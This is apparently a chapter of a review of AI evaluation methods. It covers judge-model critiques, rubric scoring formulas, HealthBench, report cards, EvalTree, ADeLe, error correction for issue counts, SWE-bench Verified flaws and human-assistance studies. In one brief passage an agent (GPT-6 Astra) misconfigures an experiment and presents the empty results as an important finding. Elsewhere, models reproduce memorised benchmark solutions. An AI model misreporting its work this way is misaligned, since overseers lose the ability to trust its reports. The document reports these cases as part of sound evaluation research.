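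The researchers also padded one summary in each pair with redundant text. The table shows the range across the five judges. Drift measures how much an explanation changed when the verdict didn't, from 0 (no change) to 1 (the greatest possible change).

| Procedure | Shift towards the padded summary | Explanations that reflect the padding | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4–11 points | 30–55% | 0.14–0.18 |
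| Structured | 9–14 points | 48–70% | 0.22–0.28 |
| Locked notes | 0–2 points | 15–26% | 0.08–0.11 |

Rewriting one summary in a more confident tone produced a similar pattern. The structured judges did worse than the plain ones in both tests, so a list of sensible criteria can evidently give a judge more ways to justify a bias. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency lead a judge to reward an assertive tone, and "completeness" could similarly lead it to reward padding.

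The comparison with structured judging may be unfair. The researchers describe the structured judge as writing notes and scores before its verdict, but the prompt they published asks only for a verdict followed by an explanation. If they used that prompt, some of the advantage of locked notes may come from writing the reasons first.

Their main measure of label influence is also hard to interpret. It is the share of the movement in verdicts that went in the label's direction, so it can be close to 1 whether the labels shifted 1% of verdicts or 50%. The plain judges scored 1 with the "true" labels and about 0 with the swapped ones. If the two summaries were equally good, judges that followed the labels should have moved by similar amounts in both conditions.

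Locked notes don't show why the judge chose those passages, or why it scored a note 3 rather than 4. The judge sees the labels while it writes its notes, so they can affect what it quotes. The printed prompt also contains the notes instruction, the scoring instruction, the summaries and the labels, and nothing except the instruction to use "only" the notes stops the judge from using the rest. The experiments with edited error lists in the previous section suggest that a judge may follow such an instruction only partly.

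A developer could make the scores depend only on the notes by sending them, without the summaries or labels, to a fresh session of the judge. But the judge would then be unable to check the notes against the summaries for errors.

Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and their judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters. Stronger judges might gain less from locked notes, or follow the instruction more reliably.

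### Calculating the score from a rubric

With a rubric, the judge decides only whether the answer meets each criterion, and a formula produces the score. Zhang and colleagues give the usual version:

score = Σ_k w_k × 1[z_k = true] / Σ_k max(w_k, 0)

Here w_k is the weight of criterion k, and the term in brackets is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 if not. The numerator is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, and the denominator is the sum of all the positive weights. Negative weights are for faults, so an answer "meets" a negative criterion by having the fault.

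A rubric for the question about lunchtime walks might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the survey can't show cause | +5 | Met | Not met |
| Offers another explanation | +3 | Met | Not met |
| Is easy to follow | +2 | Met | Met |
| Adds facts that aren't in the prompt | −4 | Not met | Met |

The positive weights add up to 10. Answer A scores (5 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 1, and Answer B scores (2 − 4) / 10 = −0.2. Avoiding invented facts does not change Answer A's score.

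Negative criteria are easy to get wrong, because the judge has to mark them "true" when the answer is bad. Zhang and colleagues explain this in their prompt with several examples. If a judge mistakenly marked the last criterion as met because Answer A handled the facts well, A's score would fall from 1 to 0.6.

Anyone with the list of decisions can recalculate the score. A critique with percentage weights, such as DeepSeek-GRM's, offers a weaker guarantee because the judge's score doesn't have to follow the weights it states. A doctor's label could still raise Answer B's score, but only by changing the judge's decision on at least one criterion. A developer who swapped the labels could then see which decision changed.

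The reader also needs to know the exact formula. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), HealthBench, OpenAI's medical test, raises any answer's negative score to 0. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), the test allows negative scores for single answers and limits only the final average to between 0 and 1. A model that scored 1 on one prompt and −0.2 on another would average 0.5 by the first method and 0.4 by the second.

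### HealthBench and agreement with physicians

HealthBench is probably the best-known test of this kind. It contains 5,000 realistic medical conversations and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 48,000 criteria for evaluating the answers. Physicians wrote the criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and +10. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks whether an answer meets them.

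To check the grader, OpenAI collected 60,896 judgments from physicians on whether answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. Macro-F1 here is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". It is a better measure than accuracy in this case because the physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of their judgments but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

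GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, with both figures ranging from 55% to 75%. That makes it a reasonable substitute for one physician, but one physician's judgment isn't always a reliable standard. In 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, the physicians who graded the same answer on the same criterion disagreed. (Most cases had only two graders, so this implies more agreement than the 55% to 75% range, which presumably comes from a different measure.)

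Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of these disagreements. Differences in how strict individual physicians were accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their judgments, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to the case or unexplained. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but uncertainty in the medical evidence did not increase them. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although this factor explained only about 3% of the variation.

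These checks cover only a small part of the test. The physicians judged answers on 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether an answer refers an emergency to urgent care, but most criteria apply to only one conversation. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 35,028 (85%) were specific to one conversation. So agreement on the general criteria doesn't show how well GPT-4.1 applies the others.

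### Why a criterion counts as met

A rubric replaces one hard-to-explain verdict with many smaller ones. If the judge decides that Answer B is "easy to follow", the formula doesn't show why. The judge can write an explanation for each decision, but like any other critique, it may be incorrect or unfaithful. A claim about one criterion is at least easier to check than a claim about the whole answer. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian university entrance exams, the judge must also cite the relevant passage in the answer for each decision.

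Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that a judge can apply criteria well without writing an explanation. They tested two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which give a probability for each permitted verdict and no text. On a set of general HealthBench criteria, Jev matched the physicians' majority view 77.1% of the time and the Decider 75.4%. Three recent language models that reasoned first and explained their verdicts scored between 70.4% and 79.6%. The explanations may still help a reader find errors.

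A second judge's agreement is also weak evidence that a criterion was applied correctly, even when the two judges work in very different ways. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors Jev was most confident about on criteria with several levels, such as ratings of how natural a reply sounds. The language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Some of these labels may be debatable, because human raters had disagreed in many of the cases.

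The wording of a criterion also helps predict the verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a simple model could predict judges' verdicts on HealthBench data better than chance from the rubric text alone. Some criteria are easier to meet than others, and Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physicians' judgments also varied with the criterion, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that judges react to wording and pay too little attention to the answers. A fairer test would be whether the wording predicts the judges' verdicts better than it predicts the physicians'.

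### One criterion at a time or all together

A judge can assess each criterion in a separate request or read the whole rubric at once. HealthBench uses separate requests, so *Does the Citation Matter?* needed about 12 requests for every AI Overview. Reading the whole rubric at once takes fewer requests, but the judge's decision on one criterion may influence its decisions on the others.

Zhang and colleagues found that judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of their eight settings and made repeated judgments less likely to agree in seven. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more lenient, especially towards criteria near the beginning and middle of the list, and its critiques supported its verdicts much less often. The larger GPT-OSS-20B changed far less, with mixed effects on consistency. So with a weak judge, an answer's score may depend on the order of the criteria.

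The difference seems to matter less for stronger judges. Rao and Callison-Burch ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 5,003 answer-criterion pairs. Reading the whole rubric at once cut the cost by about 45% for the first two and 18% for DeepSeek, though billing differences may have reduced DeepSeek's saving. Their conclusions about how the language models compared with the decision models stayed the same. This is only indirect evidence about accuracy, because two methods can produce the same overall comparison but disagree on many individual criteria.

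One reason to separate criteria is the halo effect, in which a good general impression raises the scores for unrelated qualities. A human or model judge that likes an essay's argument might also give it high marks for spelling. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models and people on two sets of school essays, using the same list of qualities for both, and found a smaller median effect in the models. On one set, the models' median halo was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59. An earlier comparison in the same work, which used different scoring schemes for models and people, had made the models look worse than some of the human raters.

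Scoring each criterion in a separate request prevents the judge from carrying over a score from one criterion to the next. However, the judge still reads the whole answer each time, so a fluent style could raise the marks on every criterion.

### Who chooses the criteria and weights

The formula shows how the weights affect the score, but not why somebody chose them. Suppose Answer C to the question about walks says that the survey can't show cause but includes an invented fact, while Answer D offers another explanation and includes no invented facts. Both are easy to follow. With the weights above, C scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10 = 0.3 and D scores (3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5. If the penalty for invented facts were −1, the same decisions by the judge would give C a score of 0.6, and C would win.

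*GAPS* (2025) argues that the physicians who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria did not clearly explain why one mattered more than another or formally link them to the medical evidence. *GAPS* presents a rival test that generates its rubrics from clinical guidelines, so its criticism is not impartial, but the problem is real. A guideline can show where a criterion came from, but is less likely to show whether a missing warning should lower the score by 4 points or 8.

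Scores can also depend on what the rubric's writer sees. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) compared rubrics for judging sections of scientific papers. A model wrote some rubrics from the surrounding paper alone and others after also reading the human-written section. The second kind put the human text further ahead of a model's text with two different judges. The model had probably turned features of the human section into requirements. Some of those features may be real merits, but others may be just one acceptable way of writing the section.

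A single model can also have several roles. In *BLUEX v2*, Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria, judged the answers and was one of the 21 models under test. The researchers acknowledge that this may be circular. Sabiá-4 wrote the criteria with an official expected answer as a guide but saw only the criteria when judging, so any omission or error in them would affect every model's score. It might also favor answers similar to its own.

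Some developers disclose more about where their rubrics come from. The November 2026 version of *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents summarize clinical evidence, describes its rubrics as drafts. A script generated most of them from structured facts, and physicians are reviewing them. One criterion that the author drafted doesn't count until a physician confirms it. The author plans to report how many criteria the physicians keep, edit and delete, and to publish new scores. Readers can then see how much the physicians' changes affected the results.

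According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a network of more than 260 physicians has reviewed over 700,000 example answers, and their feedback becomes rubrics and criteria. The criteria therefore probably reflect medical experience, but an outside reader can't tell from this how the company resolved disagreements or decided which comments deserved a criterion.

### What the rubric leaves out

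*The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that a judge can't apply a criterion that isn't in its rubric. If Answer A also told the user to stop taking prescribed sleeping pills, it would still score 1 on the rubric above. A judge writing a free critique might mention the dangerous advice, but one that assesses only the four listed criteria has no place to record it. Making the score depend entirely on the rubric keeps a doctor's label from affecting it, but the main drawback is that a serious fault nobody expected can't affect it either.

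A developer could ask the judge to note any important fault that the rubric doesn't cover, without letting the note change the score. People could then read the notes and decide whether to add a criterion. If they added one, they would have to grade all the stored answers again, since scores from the two versions of the rubric wouldn't be comparable.

Rubrics can also reward the wrong thing when they leave out a penalty. A longer answer, for example, has more chances to meet positive criteria and may lose no points for wasting the reader's time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts HealthBench scores for length. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

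| Model | Average length in characters | Score before adjustment | Score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks behind two older models before the adjustment and first after it. The physicians' criteria and the judge's decisions are the same in both columns, so the ranking depends on how large a penalty OpenAI thinks an extra 500 characters should carry.

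The scores are also close together. OpenAI says that HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the most capable models, and recommends HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians bring to a chatbot. On the newer test, Astra scores 64.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 60.5 after the length adjustment. The penalty there is 1.47 points per 500 characters, about half the penalty on HealthBench. OpenAI publishes the unadjusted scores and average lengths for both tests, so readers who disagree with the penalty can apply a different one.

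## What critiques add to benchmark scores

A judge can return both critiques and scores for the same answers, but critiques cost more to generate and can be false or leave out what decided the verdict. Whether they are worth generating depends on what the developer wants to know: which model is better, why a model fails, how it will do on new tasks, or how certain the results are. It also depends on whether another team would get the same result.

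### Report cards

Yang, Cui and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Report Cards* (2024). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write a "report card" on each of several models for topics such as high school physics. Each card has about ten entries. According to one, Llama 3 70B understands Newton's laws well but makes mistakes with the third law when identifying pairs of forces.

The writer builds a card from 40 of the model's answers:

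1. It reads eight answers and summarizes what the model does well and badly.
2. It reads the next eight and writes another summary.
3. It adds the new summary to the card. If the card would become too long, it merges the two texts instead.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has read all 40 answers.

The card can have at most 768 words and 12 entries. When the writer read all the answers at once, its cards were usually too general and did worse on most topics in the two tests described below.

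### Matching answers to cards

If a card describes what is distinctive about a model, a reader should be able to use the card to recognize the model's answers. Yang and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 405B as the reader. It was given three new questions, two models' answers to them, and both models' cards, and had to match each card to the right answers. The test covered nine models, with 8,640 trials per topic.

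The cards were compared with two simpler methods. The first uses only which model has the higher score on the topic. It matches that model to the set with more right answers, and guesses if the sets are tied. The second gives the reader some of each model's earlier answers, usually four, instead of a card. The table shows the share of correct matches, where guessing would get 50%.

| Topic | Report cards | Higher score only | Sample answers |
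|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (high school) | 75% | 72% | 71% |
| Physics (high school) | 73% | 70% | 59% |
| Maths (college) | 71% | 68% | 64% |
| Chemistry (high school) | 71% | 70% | 59% |
| Machine learning | 66% | 65% | 63% |
| World history (high school) | 62% | 61% | 61% |
| Biology (high school) | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Accepting harmful changes to its values | 74% | 56% | 90% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 80% | 60% | 95% |
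| Chinese grammar | 78% | – | 82% |

On the first seven topics, which come from MMLU, the cards add very little. They average 69%, compared with 67% for knowing only which model scores higher. In biology, a page-long card is no more useful than that fact. The cards also worked better when the two models' scores were further apart, which suggests that the reader used them largely to work out which model was stronger.

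The comparison is somewhat unfair to the cards, because the higher-score method uses the answer key to count right answers, while the reader had to work out for itself which answers were right. The reader might have made more matches if it had been given the key.

Cards are much more useful for the two tests of behavior, where they beat the higher-score method by 18 and 20 points. Sample answers did better still, but largely because models have recognizable habits, such as opening with "As an AI language model". The cards describe more than a model's style, since they did best when the researchers removed the models' reasoning and left only their final choices, and also on MMLU after another model had paraphrased the answers.

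### Recovering a ranking from the cards

In a second test, Yang and colleagues checked whether the cards rank 17 models in the same way as the models' answers do. GPT-4o mini read two cards at a time and chose the better model. The researchers turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player's rating R changes to R′ after each game:

- R′ = R + 32 × (S − E)
- E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opponent − R) / 400))

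S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is the expected result. Every model starts at 1200, so a new model that beats another new model rises to 1216. Beating a higher-rated model earns more points.

They then calculated a second set of ratings from the answers themselves. On MMLU, a model wins if it answers a question correctly and its opponent doesn't. They measured the agreement between the two sets with R², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. It would be 1 if the ratings from the cards predicted those from the answers perfectly, and 0 if they didn't help at all.

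On both MMLU and Chinese grammar, the cards had a higher R² than sample answers or the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena. (Yang and colleagues call this agreement "faithfulness", but it doesn't concern what caused a verdict.)

This is good evidence that the cards reflect how well the models did. It is little reason to prefer cards to scores, because a plain score on the same MMLU questions would reproduce the ranking almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues point out that the cards need only two comparisons for each pair of models, while the answers need 120. But on a multiple-choice test, those 120 comparisons only check which answers are marked right, which takes almost no computation. Needing fewer comparisons matters more for Chinese grammar, where a judge model had to compare the answers.

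### Human ratings and newer models

Eighteen volunteers also rated the cards from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity, and the average over 230 sets of ratings was above 4 for all three. However, the volunteers saw only excerpts that a language model had picked as relevant to a particular question. They had no score to compare the excerpts with, so the ratings don't show whether they learned more from the excerpts than they would have from a score.

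No other team appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models. The result could well change, because a card's usefulness depends on the model reading it. In a smaller experiment on four MMLU topics, Llama 3.1 405B matched 70% to 84% of the answers correctly, while Llama 3 8B matched only 43% to 49%, which is worse than guessing. With a stronger model reading them, the cards' small lead over scores might widen. A stronger model might also detect more when writing the cards, although newer models make fewer simple mistakes to detect.

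### Which model is better

A score is usually the easiest way to compare two models, but the result depends on the tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

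This shows the limits of the index, but not that critiques are better than scores, because a score on more realistic tasks could also show those limits. However, such tests can be small. An earlier round had only 11 tasks, with one attempt at each (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so one or two unlucky attempts could noticeably lower a model's average.

A model that ranks first overall can still be weak in one field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering. A developer choosing between models would learn more from the test closest to the intended use than from a longer critique of answers to unrelated questions.

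### Why a model fails

Written reasons are more useful for explaining a score. In the earlier round of Epoch's test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the criteria on average, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes quite different faults in their work.

Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of a mistake in its set-up. Fable designed a chart with far too much information in it, although it had many examples of Epoch's simpler style. A developer who knew this might tell Astra to investigate empty results before interpreting them, and give Fable a limit on what a chart can include. The identical scores suggest neither change. (These are people's observations, and a judge model might not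 have noticed the same faults.)

More detailed scores can partly explain a benchmark result. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but that Fable led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A developer can see from these scores which subject to investigate, but not what Astra gets wrong there.

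A critique can be just as vague. One MMLU question asks how many ways there are to choose three cards of different suits from a standard deck. There are 4 ways to choose the suits and 13 cards in each, so the answer is 4 × 13³ = 8,788. Llama 3 8B answered 13 × 12 × 11 = 1,716. It left out the choice of suits and wrongly counted one card fewer in each new suit.

The model's report card says that the model "struggles with combinatorial concepts". Yang and colleagues present this as an accurate description of the error. It is true, but the developer could have learned much the same thing from a low score on combinatorics questions. The critique would have been more useful if it had identified the two mistakes.

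### Finding weaknesses from scores alone

*EvalTree* can produce descriptions like this without reading any critiques. A language model names the capability that each question tests, an algorithm repeatedly groups similar capabilities to form a tree, and a language model names each group. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% right on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry with trigonometry.

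The method lists a branch as a weakness if its accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the developer sets. Suppose the threshold is 60% and the model gets 15 of a branch's 40 questions right. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would do that badly less than once in 100 tries, so the branch qualifies. Its larger sub-branches must also qualify. Otherwise the list could include "algebra" when the model is bad only at abstract algebra. (The method tests many branches without correcting for their number, so some may look weak by chance.)

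These weaknesses also predict results on new questions. The researchers built trees from some of a benchmark's questions, then placed other questions on them. Accuracy was generally below the threshold on the new questions that fell into weak branches. This also held for questions from other tests; for example, weaknesses found on MATH predicted poor results on a set of college maths problems.

The weaknesses were also used to choose training examples for Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on MATH improved 2.5 times as much as it did with examples covering maths in general, so the weaknesses were evidently worth working on.

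### Predicting results on unfamiliar tasks

Predicting results on a different kind of task is harder. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that an average score is a poor guide even within a single test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, an American school maths competition, but a prediction based only on that average would give it the same chance of solving the easiest problem as the hardest.

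ADeLe rates the questions instead of critiquing the answers. A language model rates each question from 0 to "5 or more" on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, understanding other people, and knowledge of particular subjects. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the ratings describe what a fully competent solver would need to answer correctly. The rated collection has 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

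One question might ask where Sally will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away. It could rate 4 for understanding other people and 0 for working with quantities. Results on many such questions give the tested model an ability level on each scale. The simplest prediction compares the two sets of numbers:

- the model's abilities: (1, 2, 4, 2)
- the question's demands: (0, 4, 1, 0)

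The model will probably fail, because the question requires level 4 on the second scale and the model has reached only level 2. This gap would also explain the failure, and someone can check that explanation against other questions that require the same level.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and trained a program to predict from a question's demand levels whether a model would answer it correctly. It did better than programs based on numerical representations of the text or on a language model fine-tuned for the purpose. Its advantage was largest on new tasks and benchmarks.

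Critiques don't yet have comparable supporting evidence. SkillVerse uses critiques to predict weaknesses, but its success rate comes from a different kind of test. A critique might still help where ADeLe can't, by identifying the mistake a model makes, since a low ability level shows only what kind of question is too hard. ADeLe also relies on a language model's judgment, but that model judges the questions and not the answers, so any errors affect every tested model in the same way.

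### How certain a score or an issue count is

The sampling error of a simple score is easy to calculate. If a share p of n answers is wrong, the standard error is:

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If 130 of 1,000 answers are wrong, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points, and an approximate 95% interval for the error rate is 13% ± 2.1 points. This assumes that the questions are a random sample of those that matter and that the marking is correct.

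Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for its index. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 (140.9 to 143.7), and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (142.6 to 147.3). The intervals overlap, so Gemini's lead is uncertain.

An issue count has the same sampling error and also the judge's own errors. Suppose a judge reports invented facts in 13% of 1,000 answers. Checks by people have shown that it catches 80% of the answers that really contain invented facts, and wrongly accuses 5% of those that don't. If t is the true share, then:

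- 0.13 = 0.80 × t + 0.05 × (1 − t)
- t = (0.13 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.75 = 0.107

So about 10.7% of the answers contain invented facts, or 107 in 1,000. The judge caught about 85 of them and wrongly accused about 45 others, so a third of its accusations were false. In general, if q is the share that the judge flags, s the share of real faults it catches and f its rate of false alarms:

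t = (q − f) / (s − f)

The correction can change a comparison between models considerably. If the same judge flags 9% of another model's answers, the corrected figure is 0.04 / 0.75, or 5.3%. The first model's estimated rate of invented facts is then twice the second's, up from about 1.4 times before correction.

But the corrected figure is less certain than the raw one. Dividing by 0.75 widens the interval from ± 2.1 to ± 2.8 points, and the 80% and 5% are also estimates. Suppose they come from a separate sample of 200 answers by the same model, in which people found 20 answers with invented facts. The judge had flagged 16 of those 20 and 9 of the other 180. Including the uncertainty in these two rates widens the interval to about ± 5.3 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

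The human count, 20 out of 200, gives an estimate of 10% ± 4.2 points. For this one model, the developer would do better to use that estimate and ignore the judge. The correction becomes worthwhile when a developer can use the same two error rates for many models. This requires the judge to make errors at the same rates for each model, which it probably won't do if it favors text from related models.

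A score from a judge model needs the same correction. Even a score from a program can be badly wrong if the program rejects good answers.

### When the benchmark is at fault

SWE-bench Verified, until recently a standard test of programming, has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model changes the code, and automatic tests it can't see check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company, which released the test in 2024, has stopped reporting scores on it.

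OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the automatic tests require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working solution can fail because it uses another name. In another, the tests check fixes for three bugs, but the description covers only one.

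Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved all the others and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the test's limits may partly explain the slow progress. The engineers chose problems that a model often failed, so flaws are probably less common in the rest.

Some models had also seen the answers during training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the problems, and each could reproduce details of some original solutions or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model recalled in its reasoning which version of the software had introduced it. This was scored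 as an ordinary success, and only the written reasoning showed how the model might have got the setting right.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed". Mantell and Stewart report the results of eight other reviews that Epoch announced in October 2026: one benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four lacked enough information for a decision.

Critiques could help find unfair tests. If a judge writes that a solution works but uses a different function name, a developer has good reason to inspect the test. Critiques are less useful for detecting whether a model saw a solution in training, because a memorized solution can be good and the judge may have seen it too.

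A breakdown of scores can reveal other problems. On Chatbot Arena, *EvalTree* found a branch about sensitive communication in which two weak models ranked well above GPT-4. The ranking showed the researchers where to look, but they had to read the conversations to find the cause. Many of the requests were toxic, and the site's users had shown their usual dislike of refusals.

### Whether another team gets the same result

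Any team can reproduce a score exactly from the same stored answers and answer key. Scores are less consistent when models generate new answers. For example, Epoch runs only 484 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and in February 2026 it substantially upgraded the software models use to work on them. Its scores from before and after the upgrade may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

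Index scores can also change. Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, while Epoch's October 23 newsletter gives 169 and 166. The scores most likely differ because Epoch recalculated the index as more results came in.

Critiques depend on more choices than benchmark scores do, including the judge, its instructions and the method for grouping faults. With CLEAR, the judge flagged far more of the same model's answers when only its instructions changed.

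Exact records of which models were used are especially important, and even careful researchers make mistakes in them. Yang and colleagues list Claude 3.5 Sonnet as one of the nine models in their matching test, but the version number they give belongs to the older Claude 3 Sonnet. A team repeating the test couldn't be sure which model to use, and companies eventually withdraw old models. If the original team publishes its critiques along with the answers, others can at least count the issues again and check whether the critiques are true.

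### What each method costs

Scoring answers with a program takes almost no work once the benchmark exists, but building a good benchmark can take a lot. To create SWE-bench Verified, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, 5,097 reviews in all. The later audit needed at least 828 more reviews and covered only about a quarter of the final benchmark.

Critiques are cheaper to start with because a judge can write them without an answer key or automatic tests. But the developer pays for a critique of every answer, and pays again for each new model. Summarizing the critiques, sorting them and checking their quality cost extra. A report card takes only a few calls to write, but Yang and colleagues' matching test used about a million tokens (the word fragments by which companies charge) for each pair of models on each topic, or roughly 72 million tokens per topic for the 72 pairings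 they counted.

Methods that analyze the questions are cheaper to reuse because a developer can build an *EvalTree* tree or rate questions on ADeLe's scales once, then apply the result to any number of models. *EvalTree*'s cost also doesn't rise with the number of weaknesses it finds. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH costs about 8 times as much with one rival method and about 20 times as much with another.

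Human grading is the hardest to scale. Epoch assessed 66 pieces of work, from six models on 11 tasks, and Hong and colleagues say this took more effort than most standard benchmarks. Few developers could grade thousands of answers this way.

A developer with a limited budget could score all the answers first and pay for critiques only where the scores are low or surprising. If this selects 120 of 1,000 answers, a judge writes 120 critiques instead of 1,000, and people can check a much larger share of them. This would miss faults that don't affect the score, such as a condescending tone, so the developer should also have a small random sample of the other answers critiqued.

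## Whether critiques help people understand a model

Critiques make an evaluation more transparent only if they help readers do a task better, such as finding faults in an answer, noticing when the judge is wrong, choosing a suitable model, or predicting how a model will do on new prompts. Most experiments with people have tested the first two.

### Finding flaws in summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model at OpenAI to criticize summaries of stories and articles. Paid labelers then listed the faults in other summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden, so the researchers knew of at least one fault that labelers should find in them.

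The labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. With the critiques, they also listed more valid faults in these summaries, an average of 0.96 per summary instead of 0.62. About the same share of their criticisms were valid (71% with the critiques, 73% without), but because they made more criticisms, the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

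Assisted labelers took most of their criticisms from the model and edited only 15.3% of those. The critiques also lowered their average rating of ordinary model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. These summaries had no known correct rating, so the drop shows that the critiques influenced the labelers, but not that the ratings became more accurate.

### Finding bugs in code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to point out errors in ChatGPT's code. Contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python reviewed code with known bugs, usually for about 50 minutes per example. Some worked alone, and others started from an editable critique from CriticGPT. Contractors then rated the reviews without knowing who or what had written them.

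CriticGPT caught far more deliberately inserted bugs than people working alone. For naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's answers, people wrote more comprehensive reviews with CriticGPT's help than without it, but these reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. People improved on CriticGPT's critiques mainly by removing invented bugs and trivial complaints, although their reviews still contained more of these than reviews by people working alone.

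In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training answers that a first person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers did so for 6% of "flawless" answers. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it reported problems in a quarter of all the answers, 24% of those would be 6% of the total, the same rate as without critiques. Some reviewers may also have accepted a critique because it sounded convincing.

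Poor explanations can be worse than none, at least when another model has to act on them. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) had models repair 12 bugs with and without written explanations of what had gone wrong. Repairs succeeded more often when the explanations were better, but with the worst ones a model could do worse than with none.

### Marking alongside a judge

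*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested whether a judge model's reasons improve people's own marks. Twelve people with teaching experience marked 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. They marked every video once on their own, then saw the model's scores and reasons and could revise their marks.

The average distance between the experts' marks and a reference score fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. However, the researcher who set the reference scores had read the judge's comments. With references based only on the experts' first marks, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group marked the videos twice without the judge, so some of the gain may come from practice.

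The experts also agreed more with each other after seeing the judge's output. Dong and colleagues treat this as independent evidence that the judge helped, but 12 people who read the same comments would probably agree more even if the comments were wrong.

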